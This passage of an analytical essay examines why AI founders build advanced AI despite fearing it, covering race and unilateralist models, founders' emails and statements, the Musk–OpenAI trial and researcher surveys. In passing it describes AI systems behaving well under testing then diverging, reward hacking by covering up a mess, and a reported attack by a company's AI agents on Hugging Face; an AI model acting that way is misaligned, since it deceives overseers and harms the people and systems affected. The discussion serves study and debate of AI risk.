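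Bostrom also considers timing the more realistic question. On his figures, a person alive today has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying in a given year, so when the risk from AI is 25%, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk to about 23%. In his model the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. If safety work is very slow, an early launch can be better because waiting reduces the risk so little. For many settings he recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and pausing briefly before full deployment. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58 and wonders whether AI will kill him before he turns 65, is one of the people whose life expectancy Bostrom's policy is supposed to raise.

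The disagreement depends partly on how fast safety research lowers the risk, which these models take as an input. Some developers argue that a pause should come later because the best safety research needs stronger AI models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that postponing a 12-month pause for this reason is worthwhile only if stronger AI models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have gone out of date. Postponing the pause also leaves less protection against the hazards that come before it.

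### Joining a race that is already under way

One company cannot decide when the world gets superintelligence, because its rivals may carry on while it waits. The replacement argument starts from this fact and can be tested with four numbers. Suppose the rivals would cause a catastrophe with probability r0 if the company stayed out. If the company enters, it has a probability s of building superintelligence first, and would then cause a catastrophe with probability r1. Its entry also makes the rivals hurry, which adds d to their risk. Total risk after entry is s × r1 + (1 − s) × (r0 + d), which is lower than r0 only if s × (r0 − r1) is greater than (1 − s) × d.

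With invented values of 20% for r0, 12% for r1 and 0.3 for s, entry lowers the total risk only if d is below about 3.4 percentage points. If the newcomer adds 2 points to its rivals' risk, the total falls from 20% to 19%, but if it adds 5 points, the total rises to 21.1%. A company can therefore be much more careful than its rivals and still raise the total risk, because seven times out of ten its only effect is to speed up a rival. The company may also overestimate its own care. If r1 is really 18%, entry lowers the total risk only if d is below about 0.9 points.

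The results get worse when several founders reason this way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four companies enter one after another, and each entry adds 2 points to everyone's risk. Each founder believes her company would have a 12% risk and a 30% chance of winning, but in fact none of the four is more careful than the companies already racing. The first founder expects to lower the total risk by 1 point but raises it from 20% to 22%. Each mistaken entry strengthens the case for the next, because the rivals are now more dangerous. By their own calculations, the second founder would lower the risk by 1.6 points, the third by 2.2 and the fourth by 2.8. After all four have entered, the risk is 28%.

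Even if the first founder had been right about his company's care, the later entrants would have reduced his chance of winning from 30% to about 10%. Buterin's complaint that any competitor can call itself the good guy therefore matters in practice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race and describes a related problem, the "Saviour's Trap", that arises when the players invest different amounts in safety.

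Under the formula, a founder could also have been wrong to start a company and still be right not to close it. Suppose the company's entry added 5 percentage points to its rivals' risk, and that they would slow down only enough to remove 1 of those points if it left. The total risk is then 21.1% if the company stays and 24% if it leaves. Judging a developer's use of the replacement argument therefore requires knowing whether he used it to justify joining the race or staying in it.

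### How competition wears down a careful company

So far the company's own risk has been a fixed number, but competition can raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard model of this effect. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose safety s, the project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

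The solution is an equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that number is 1 or more. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. Setting µ to 2, an arbitrary choice, gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
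|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' positions also raises the risk. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more to gain from cutting corners than a team that knows nothing about its position. Extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

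All the teams in the *Racing to the Precipice* model understand the danger perfectly and would suffer fully from a disaster. They cut corners anyway, so fear of a catastrophe is not enough to make a team cautious. However, the teams cannot choose to stay out of the race. The model can therefore explain why a worried company becomes less careful once it is racing, but not why its founders started the company.

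*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people playing a simplified AI race. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind than when they were ahead, and they were more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. The players weren't running AI companies and no lives were at risk, so the experiment gives modest support to the model's account of how racers behave.

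In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster companies go because they compete. His model follows three laboratories from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. When they race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability falls to about 4%. If they still race but each must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the probability is still 54%.

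The gap has two causes. A laboratory that speeds up adds to a hazard that all three share, so it counts only part of the harm, and it also improves its own odds of winning the commercial prize. At racing speed, an extra month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If impatience and the shared hazard were the only influences, a laboratory would refuse the delay only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075. Gan attributes the difference between the two figures to the contest for the prize.

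Gan's figures are illustrative. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the laboratories raced at the speed he had assumed. The contest therefore accounts for whatever speed the other forces in the model do not explain, and its strength is not evidence that real companies race for the prize. The directions of the effects are more useful to a worried founder than their sizes. In the cases Gan calculates, total risk rises with the number of laboratories, so d in the replacement argument is probably above zero. When one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. This supports the claim some developers make that stopping alone would achieve little, but not the stronger claim that it would achieve nothing.

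Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed of AI development. Whenever the more advanced company's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. They summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs.

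When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), constant racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. The reverse is true above (1 − g)α. Between these cutoffs both can be equilibria, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. If the leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader has to race again once the rival catches up, and it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. If both companies paced themselves, both would be better off than in a race.

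Developers who call for a joint slowdown but will not slow down alone behave as the model predicts for this middle range. This is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem, because *Cooperating against Catastrophe* opens with Amodei's call for a slowdown, so the behaviour was already known when the model was built. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that always races, so a company that believed the danger was that great would have a selfish reason to slow down. The model leaves out concern for the public, which would add to that reason and make continued racing even harder to explain in a company that cares about other people.

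Secrecy makes joint restraint harder to sustain in the middle range. If companies see each other's models only after a delay, a company that breaks an agreement can build a larger lead before anyone responds. If the delay is long enough, joint restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

### The most optimistic of five developers

The unilateralist's curse can arise without selfish motives or rivals. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, assume that everyone able to start a project wants what is best for all and estimates its value with some random error. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

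Suppose, for illustration, that the true value of building superintelligence is −1 and that developers' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the value to be positive. With five independent developers, the chance that all get it right is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so the chance that at least one builds is 58%. The first to build is likely to be the most optimistic of the five. The highest of the five estimates is about +0.16 on average, so the builder may seem like a sensible person who weighed the matter and judged building slightly worthwhile.

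A developer who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it, much as an experienced bidder at an auction bids below his estimate because the winner has usually overestimated. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if four people can each act, and good and bad projects are equally likely beforehand, each should go ahead only if their own estimate of the project's value is above about 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related objection that people often mistake the curse for a flaw in agents as such.

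A vote would also help. In the invented example, the chance that at least three of the five developers wrongly favour building is about 3%. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who could have gained that ability but decided early on that the project was a bad idea. This is a serious problem for AI, because a vote among the heads of frontier developers would exclude most of the people whose fears kept them from starting a company.

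The calculation assumes independent errors, but the founders of the leading companies were hardly independent, since several came from one small circle. If they all made the same error, the chance that at least one of five developers would build would fall back to 16%, the same as for a single developer. The model also assumes that a project's value does not depend on who carries it out, which the replacement argument denies. The curse also applies to a founder's estimate of how much safer his company is than the others, so believing it is safer does not exempt him.

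*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites the historical record to defend people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now consider progress, and that Daniel Ellsberg might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had followed the principle they propose. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

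The curse needs only random error, but overconfidence would make it worse. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had participants choose whether to enter a market where only a limited number of entrants could profit. Chance determined the entrants' ranking in some rounds, and skill determined it in others. More people entered when skill mattered, and the difference was greatest among volunteers who had signed up knowing that it would. Collins explains in *Overconfidence* that these volunteers seemed to forget that the others had also signed up because they thought they were good. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. An AI founder could make the same mistake by comparing his concern for safety with that of the average technology executive, when his rivals also started companies because they were worried.

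Later experiments make the comparison less certain. Collins reports that Moore and colleagues found in 2007 that too many people entered a market only when it looked easy, and too few when it looked hard. Making superintelligence safe looks very hard, so this finding suggests founders would stay away, unless they were judging how easy it would be to build a successful company. Grieco and Hogarth also found in an experiment that overconfidence itself played no role. In their account, people like uncertain gambles in areas where they feel competent. An AI researcher might therefore accept a gamble on AI that he would refuse on engineered viruses, without overrating his own ability.

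## What the founders wrote before and after they had companies

Dated documents are better evidence of what the founders thought than formal models, which cannot show it. The documents show whether a founder feared AI before he started his company and whether his private statements matched his public ones.

The table gives an early, firmly dated sign of concern for each of six founders.

| Founder | Early sign of concern | Position at the time | First frontier developer he co-founded |
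|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | June 2008, doctoral thesis | Doctoral student | DeepMind (2010) |
| Dario Amodei | October 2013, recorded debate | Postdoctoral researcher in biophysics | Anthropic (2021) |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2014, terms of DeepMind's sale to Google | Head of DeepMind | DeepMind (2010) |
| Elon Musk | June 2014, television interview | Head of Tesla and SpaceX, investor in DeepMind | OpenAI (2015) |
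| Sam Altman | February 2015, blog post | President of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups | OpenAI (2015) |
| Ilya Sutskever | January 2016, private email | Research director of OpenAI | OpenAI (2015) |

Legg, Musk and Altman warned about AI before they founded companies to build it, and Amodei was at least debating the danger before he did. The best-known statements by Hassabis and Sutskever came after they founded theirs, so their records give little evidence of whether the concern or the company came first.

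### Legg and Hassabis

Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, is mostly a mathematical attempt to define intelligence. In its closing pages, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might both avert disaster and bring unusual prosperity. He had both the hope and the fear two years before DeepMind existed, as predicted by the explanation that both come from a belief in AI's power. In his written answers of 2011, when DeepMind was less than a year old and had no product to advertise, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen.

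DeepMind did need money, however. In August 2010 Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by the institute where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. They used it to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who was already funding the institute and soon became one of DeepMind's first backers. Even then, an interest in superintelligence, including its dangers, could help founders meet investors. Legg can hardly have written his thesis with Thiel in mind, but his later statements are less clearly free of commercial interest.

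Hassabis left fewer early warnings. Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that he had once told Musk he was working on the most important project in the world, superintelligence. Musk replied that this was one reason to colonise Mars, and Hassabis said the AI would simply follow people there. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders got it to promise an ethics board as part of the deal. They would have had little reason to ask for one if they had thought the technology harmless, though asking for a board meant giving up much less than turning down the sale.

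### Amodei as the sceptic in the room

On 27 October 2013, Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky; Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Holden Karnofsky, who jointly ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. Amodei was then studying biophysics at Stanford and had no job in AI. Scott Alexander cites this debate as evidence that today's leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. But in the edited transcript (MIRI 2014), Amodei spends most of his time arguing that Yudkowsky exaggerates the difficulty.

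Yudkowsky's main example was an AI that makes people happy because, at first, that is the only way it can make them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers the world with smiley faces. The AI would behave well in every test before then, so testing could not reveal the problem. Amodei thought this would be "a very strangely written AI", since it would need a detailed understanding of human happiness to produce the smiles at first. He suggested that many systems that could end the world would first make some crippling mistake about how the world works, so an AI that worked well would also tend to be safer. Yudkowsky replied that although a safe AI has to work, an AI can work without being safe.

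Amodei also proposed practical safeguards. Engineers could have the AI print out its plans and internal state, keep its stored memory small, and limit how many rounds of feedback it had with people before they changed its design. They could also switch it off. When Yudkowsky imagined an AI predicting that tiny machines would consume the Earth in 19 years if anyone did, Amodei answered that people should switch it off anyway. But he saw a danger in an AI that treated people's reactions as part of its plans. By the middle of the discussion, he thought "the linchpin point" was transparency, meaning how easily people can inspect an AI's reasoning and how much effort they will put into it.

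Amodei was also hopeful about society. In MIRI's summary of the disagreements, he and Karnofsky hold that it is relatively easy to get people to take useful action on safety, while Yudkowsky thinks it is hard. Amodei's examples included NASA's work on asteroids and a period when, he believed, the US military research agency DARPA declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

The transcript is good evidence that Amodei took the subject seriously before he could profit from it, but poor evidence that he was already raising the alarm. Taken alone, his record even fits the advertising explanation, which predicts milder warnings before the company existed. What the five participants did later also fits selection for optimism, though five acquaintances are a very small sample. Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic, never built a frontier model and now wants an international halt. Amodei,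 who thought inspection and cooperation were achievable, founded a frontier developer, Anthropic, which Karnofsky, another of the hopeful participants, joined in 2025.

The conversation was also less private than a leaked email. MIRI edited and paraphrased the recording, partly to keep some of the content private, and published its summary only once all five participants were happy with it.

Amodei moved into AI in 2014. In June 2016, while working for Google, he published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Steinhardt, Chris Olah and three other researchers. *Concrete Problems* describes five ways a badly designed system might cause accidents. Its main example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its goal doesn't include protecting vases, or cover up a mess because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Covering up the mess is an example of reward hacking, which resembles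 Yudkowsky's smiley faces on a small scale. So does another of the five problems, in which a system meets conditions unlike those in its training. Within three years Amodei went from doubting this type of failure to proposing research on milder forms of it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) argues that accidents can be discussed usefully without invoking extreme scenarios. Amodei and his co-authors may have believed this, or they may have been tactful towards colleagues who disliked talk of doom. Either way, examples such as a robot breaking a vase would be an odd way to advertise an all-powerful technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) remembers the period differently, saying that the lack of easy answers made him ask whether to work in the field at all. He wrote that account ten years later as head of Anthropic, so it is weaker evidence of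 his state of mind in 2016 than the paper is.

### How Musk and Altman came to found OpenAI

Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might turn out to be dangerous, and not to make money. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research. Because the donation was large and he had no AI company of his own to promote, it is among the better early evidence that his concern was sincere.

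Musk's donation also meant that from early 2015, anyone who wanted to work on AI safety had a rich potential backer. Two years later OpenAI received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky led, and he joined OpenAI's board. Amodei was working at OpenAI by then. Early warnings can't have been meant to sell a finished product, but from 2015 onwards they could have been meant to raise money.

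Altman published two blog posts on superhuman machine intelligence in February and March 2015. He thought an engineered virus was more likely than such a machine to cause a disaster, but less likely to kill every human. He wrote that a machine might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal, even if it wasn't evil. In the second post he asked governments to regulate the technology. His suggestions included companies regularly showing regulators what their systems could do, outside reviews of parts of the code, and a human decision before each step of a system's self-improvement.

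Altman thanked several people for reading drafts of his most famous warning, including three of the five participants in the 2013 debate (Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser). He gave Amodei particular thanks. Altman's and Amodei's early statements come from the same conversation among friends, so they are not independent discoveries of the danger.

In June 2015 Altman told an audience at an Airbnb event that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "there will be great companies" in the meantime. The line sounds like a joke, and his job as president of Y Combinator was to look for great companies, though people often quote it as a confession of cynicism. It shows that he could speak of extinction and commercial opportunity in the same sentence six months before OpenAI was founded.

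Altman's emails to Musk, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, are more informative. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had decided it almost certainly could not. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a kind of Manhattan Project at Y Combinator, in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would be paid as if they worked at a start-up.

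Altman made the replacement argument in this private email to Musk before OpenAI existed. It is the strongest single document in favour of that explanation. But Musk was a possible donor who had just spent $10 million on AI safety and feared Google in particular. To win him over, Altman would have made much the same case whatever he believed.

In an email a month later, Altman filled in the details. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and that Musk's public support would help with recruiting even if Musk had no time for the project. Altman also had a letter calling for regulation ready to publish. He suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way, so that he could present the letter as the thoughts of someone now doing the work. Musk agreed to everything. Altman had already published similar proposals in March, so he did not invent the warning for the occasion.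 But he did choose when to issue it partly by how it would look, a mild form of the strategic behaviour critics suspect.

### Private words that differed from public ones

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish their work. Within weeks, Sutskever warned Musk, Altman and their co-founder Greg Brockman in writing that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, at least "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

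OpenAI's leaders thus privately expected to abandon a principle they were publicly using to attract staff. But Sutskever's private view of the danger was at least as grave as anything in the company's announcement. This is the reverse of what the advertising explanation predicts and fits the recruitment explanation well.

The emails also show that much of the fear concerned rivals. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he expected very bad results if it won. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They reminded him that they had started OpenAI to avoid an AI dictatorship and that he feared Hassabis might create one. In the same email they asked Altman why the CEO title mattered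 so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Each founder thought the technology too dangerous for somebody else to control, and they soon came to worry about one another for the same reason.

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes later memos in which OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, raised similar doubts and alleged a series of deceptions and manipulations by Altman. Both men then left to found competing companies. The memos concern Altman's honesty and are not evidence about whether he fears AI, but they help explain why people who feared it would leave one frontier developer to start another, because the replacement argument applies equally to an untrusted colleague and an untrusted competitor.

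### How the lawsuit ended

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its non-profit mission. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to reject his claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). They found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's unanimous finding and dismissed the case. She said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal.

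One relevant factual dispute at the trial was whether Musk knew of OpenAI's plans all along. In PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the other co-founders maintain that he did. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that the deadline depended on when Musk knew of the harms he alleged. The verdict therefore counts somewhat against any claim that he was long deceived about OpenAI's commercial direction, but it doesn't settle what anyone believed in 2015 about the danger of AI.

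OpenAI and Musk each chose their documents to win an argument. OpenAI published Sutskever's email about openness in March 2024 to show that Musk had accepted a less open company. Musk's lawyers later produced emails that stressed the charitable mission, because his case depended on it. They also quoted a 2017 journal in which Brockman asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. OpenAI then published longer extracts and accused Musk of quoting selectively. Its lawyers argued that Musk, who by then owned xAI, was using the lawsuit to slow down a competitor.

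These documents are most reliable where they did not help the side that released them. OpenAI wanted readers to notice Musk's "Yup", and Sutskever's fear of an unsafe AI happened to be in the same email. Altman's May 2015 email deserves more caution because its talk of a non-profit that served the world was useful to Musk. Brockman's journal shows that a founder could think about both wealth and danger in the same year. Nobody outside the companies knows what the unreleased emails contain.

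### Altman's changes of tone

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a sentence Altman had written in 2015 about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman replied about jobs. When another witness, Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the technology could cause significant harm to the world and could go "quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, although he signed the Statement on AI Risk two weeks later.

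Someone using the risk of extinction to advertise a product would probably have taken the opportunity Blumenthal gave him. Altman's evasiveness fits performative optimism better. Yet he also signed the statement, which reached a much larger audience than the hearing, so his behaviour in May 2023 is hard to explain by one motive.

In July 2024, Altman's main worry appeared to be China. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) reports that he wanted a U.S.-led coalition to ensure that a democratic vision of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. He complained that governments weren't taking the matter seriously enough and said that the democratic world had to "win here". In 2015, he had wanted someone other than Google to develop AI first. The rival he feared had changed from a company to a country, but both times he concluded that his side should build AI quickly.

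He sounded more solemn by the end of 2025. At a lunch in New York that December, someone asked him whether he felt like J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) records that he spoke of AI transforming human history over a long period and said he felt the weight of responsibility. In September 2026, after the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, he welcomed Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. He also suggested that OpenAI might delay its stock market listing to focus on safety, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

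His latest change followed new evidence of danger, as epistemic humility predicts. It also followed a public scandal at his own company, when a chief executive would be under pressure to sound worried whatever he thought. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both tentatively planning to list their shares as soon as the end of 2026. Altman would lose something from an actual delay but little from suggesting that there might be one. The emails released in the lawsuit mostly date from OpenAI's first few years, so they reveal little about what he privately believed when he made these later statements.

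### Amodei's argument for building

Amodei's public position has moved in the opposite direction, from scepticism in 2013 to one of the gravest warnings by any chief executive in 2026. He doesn't fit the idea that people who build AI gradually talk themselves out of their fears. His reasons for continuing to build have also changed, which matters more than his growing alarm.

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably, and that the problem might be easy, hard or practically impossible. If it was impossible, Anthropic saw its task as gathering the evidence and warning others. The company said it needed to build large models because some dangers, and some ways of reducing them, appear only in such models. It also said it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had finished the first version of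 Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to customers only when other companies' products had come closer to matching it.

Anthropic emphasized different things to investors. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a fundraising document in which Anthropic proposed to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A company could honestly hold both positions, for example by training a powerful model and delaying its release. But a reader of *Core Views* would not have guessed that Anthropic was offering investors a share in a possibly permanent lead. As at OpenAI, the private and public statements differed about the company's ambitions, which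 is not evidence that anyone's fear was insincere.

By September 2026, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He illustrates the benefits with two examples from his family: his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Anthropic's "middle way" is to build carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something that AI companies compete on, which he calls the race to the top.

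The essay also gives his reason for opposing a pause in 2023. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two would now be useful. He wrote this three years after declining to sign the pause letter, so it may be a justification he found later. But *Core Views*, which Anthropic published in the same month as the letter, had already argued that safety research needs more capable models.

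Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly behaved group of agents might attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Changing his position in response to specific new evidence is consistent with epistemic humility. Some critics, however, called the chief executives' informal agreement a cartel, and Cyprus Mail reports that Chinese state media accused him of using Cold War tactics to preserve an American monopoly.

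The second essay, in November, contains his fullest defence of building AI at all. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something seems wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice throw. This is close to what he told Yudkowsky in 2013, when he expected inspection and careful design to remove much of the danger. People who accept this view will see a strong case for having careful developers, but it won't persuade those who think nobody can yet make such a system safe.

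Amodei then explains how one careful company could make all the others safer. Competitors can copy the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so other companies adopt them to compete for staff. Its published analyses of risk help the public and governments supervise the industry. He adds that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His argument therefore goes beyond the replacement argument. In the entry calculation, it amounts to claiming that Anthropic's influence lowers the risk from its rivals by more than competing with them raises it.

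He also rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The replacement argument supports only "infeasible", so it cannot be his only reason for building. Even if every competitor agreed to stop, he would still object to losing the benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic would be the judge of that, and a company whose founders chose this work because they were hopeful is likely to be among the last to reach that conclusion.

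In the November essay, Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He had known of this objection since at least 2013, when he and Steinhardt were working on reforms to make science more honest. He brought up Yudkowsky's worry that even these reforms might do harm by speeding up AI more than safety research. In 2026 he answers that Anthropic has given up revenue or parts of its lead at many points, and that its record justifies the strategy as a whole.

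Amodei does not say how large either effect is, and his own footnote makes the answer harder to accept. He notes there that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. A close follower would then keep part of the influence while doing less to speed everyone up, which is roughly the position Anthropic described for itself in March 2023. Even if Amodei's case for building AI carefully is sound, it leaves open why the careful company has to be in the lead.

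## Surveys of AI researchers and laboratory staff

The founders' emails and essays come from about half a dozen people, but surveys reach thousands of researchers and can help show whether people at AI companies worry more than comparable people elsewhere. Strategic warning predicts that outside experts are less worried than company staff, while selection for optimism predicts that outside experts sound more worried.

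### What researchers say about extinction

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest round, from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

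Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main question. The general version asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another added a limit of 100 years, and the third asked only about disasters that happen because people cannot control AI systems.

The median answer to the general version was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%, which was Amodei's estimate in September 2025, although his covers a wider range of bad outcomes. The heads of AI companies look much less unusual compared with these researchers than with Huang or LeCun.

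The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but this overstates the change in opinion, because the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but they disagreed about speed. When asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Even with the smallest possible overlap between those who put the risk at 10% or more and those who preferred the current pace or a faster one, about one respondent in seven held both views, so the combination is not limited to chief executives.

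Newer figures on speed are much weaker evidence. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping, apparently in the same poll. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of more than nine percentage points.

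### Industry against academia

The 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, allows a direct comparison between researchers in industry and in universities. Both groups gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. The survey also asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task. These are the median answers:

| Long-run effect on humanity | Industry | Academia |
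|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Researchers in industry were as worried as academics and slightly more hopeful. This counts against strategic warning and does not support the prediction that outsiders sound more worried. The equal worry is consistent with the shared belief in AI's power. Selection for optimism predicts the extra hope, but the difference is small and could have many causes.

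The comparison has a serious weakness, because "industry" covers far more than the companies racing to build the strongest models. It also includes, for example, a researcher who improves fraud detection at a bank. The opinions of researchers at frontier companies matter most here, but Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably under-represents them, since their employers publish less and less at the six venues.

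### Who answers the questions

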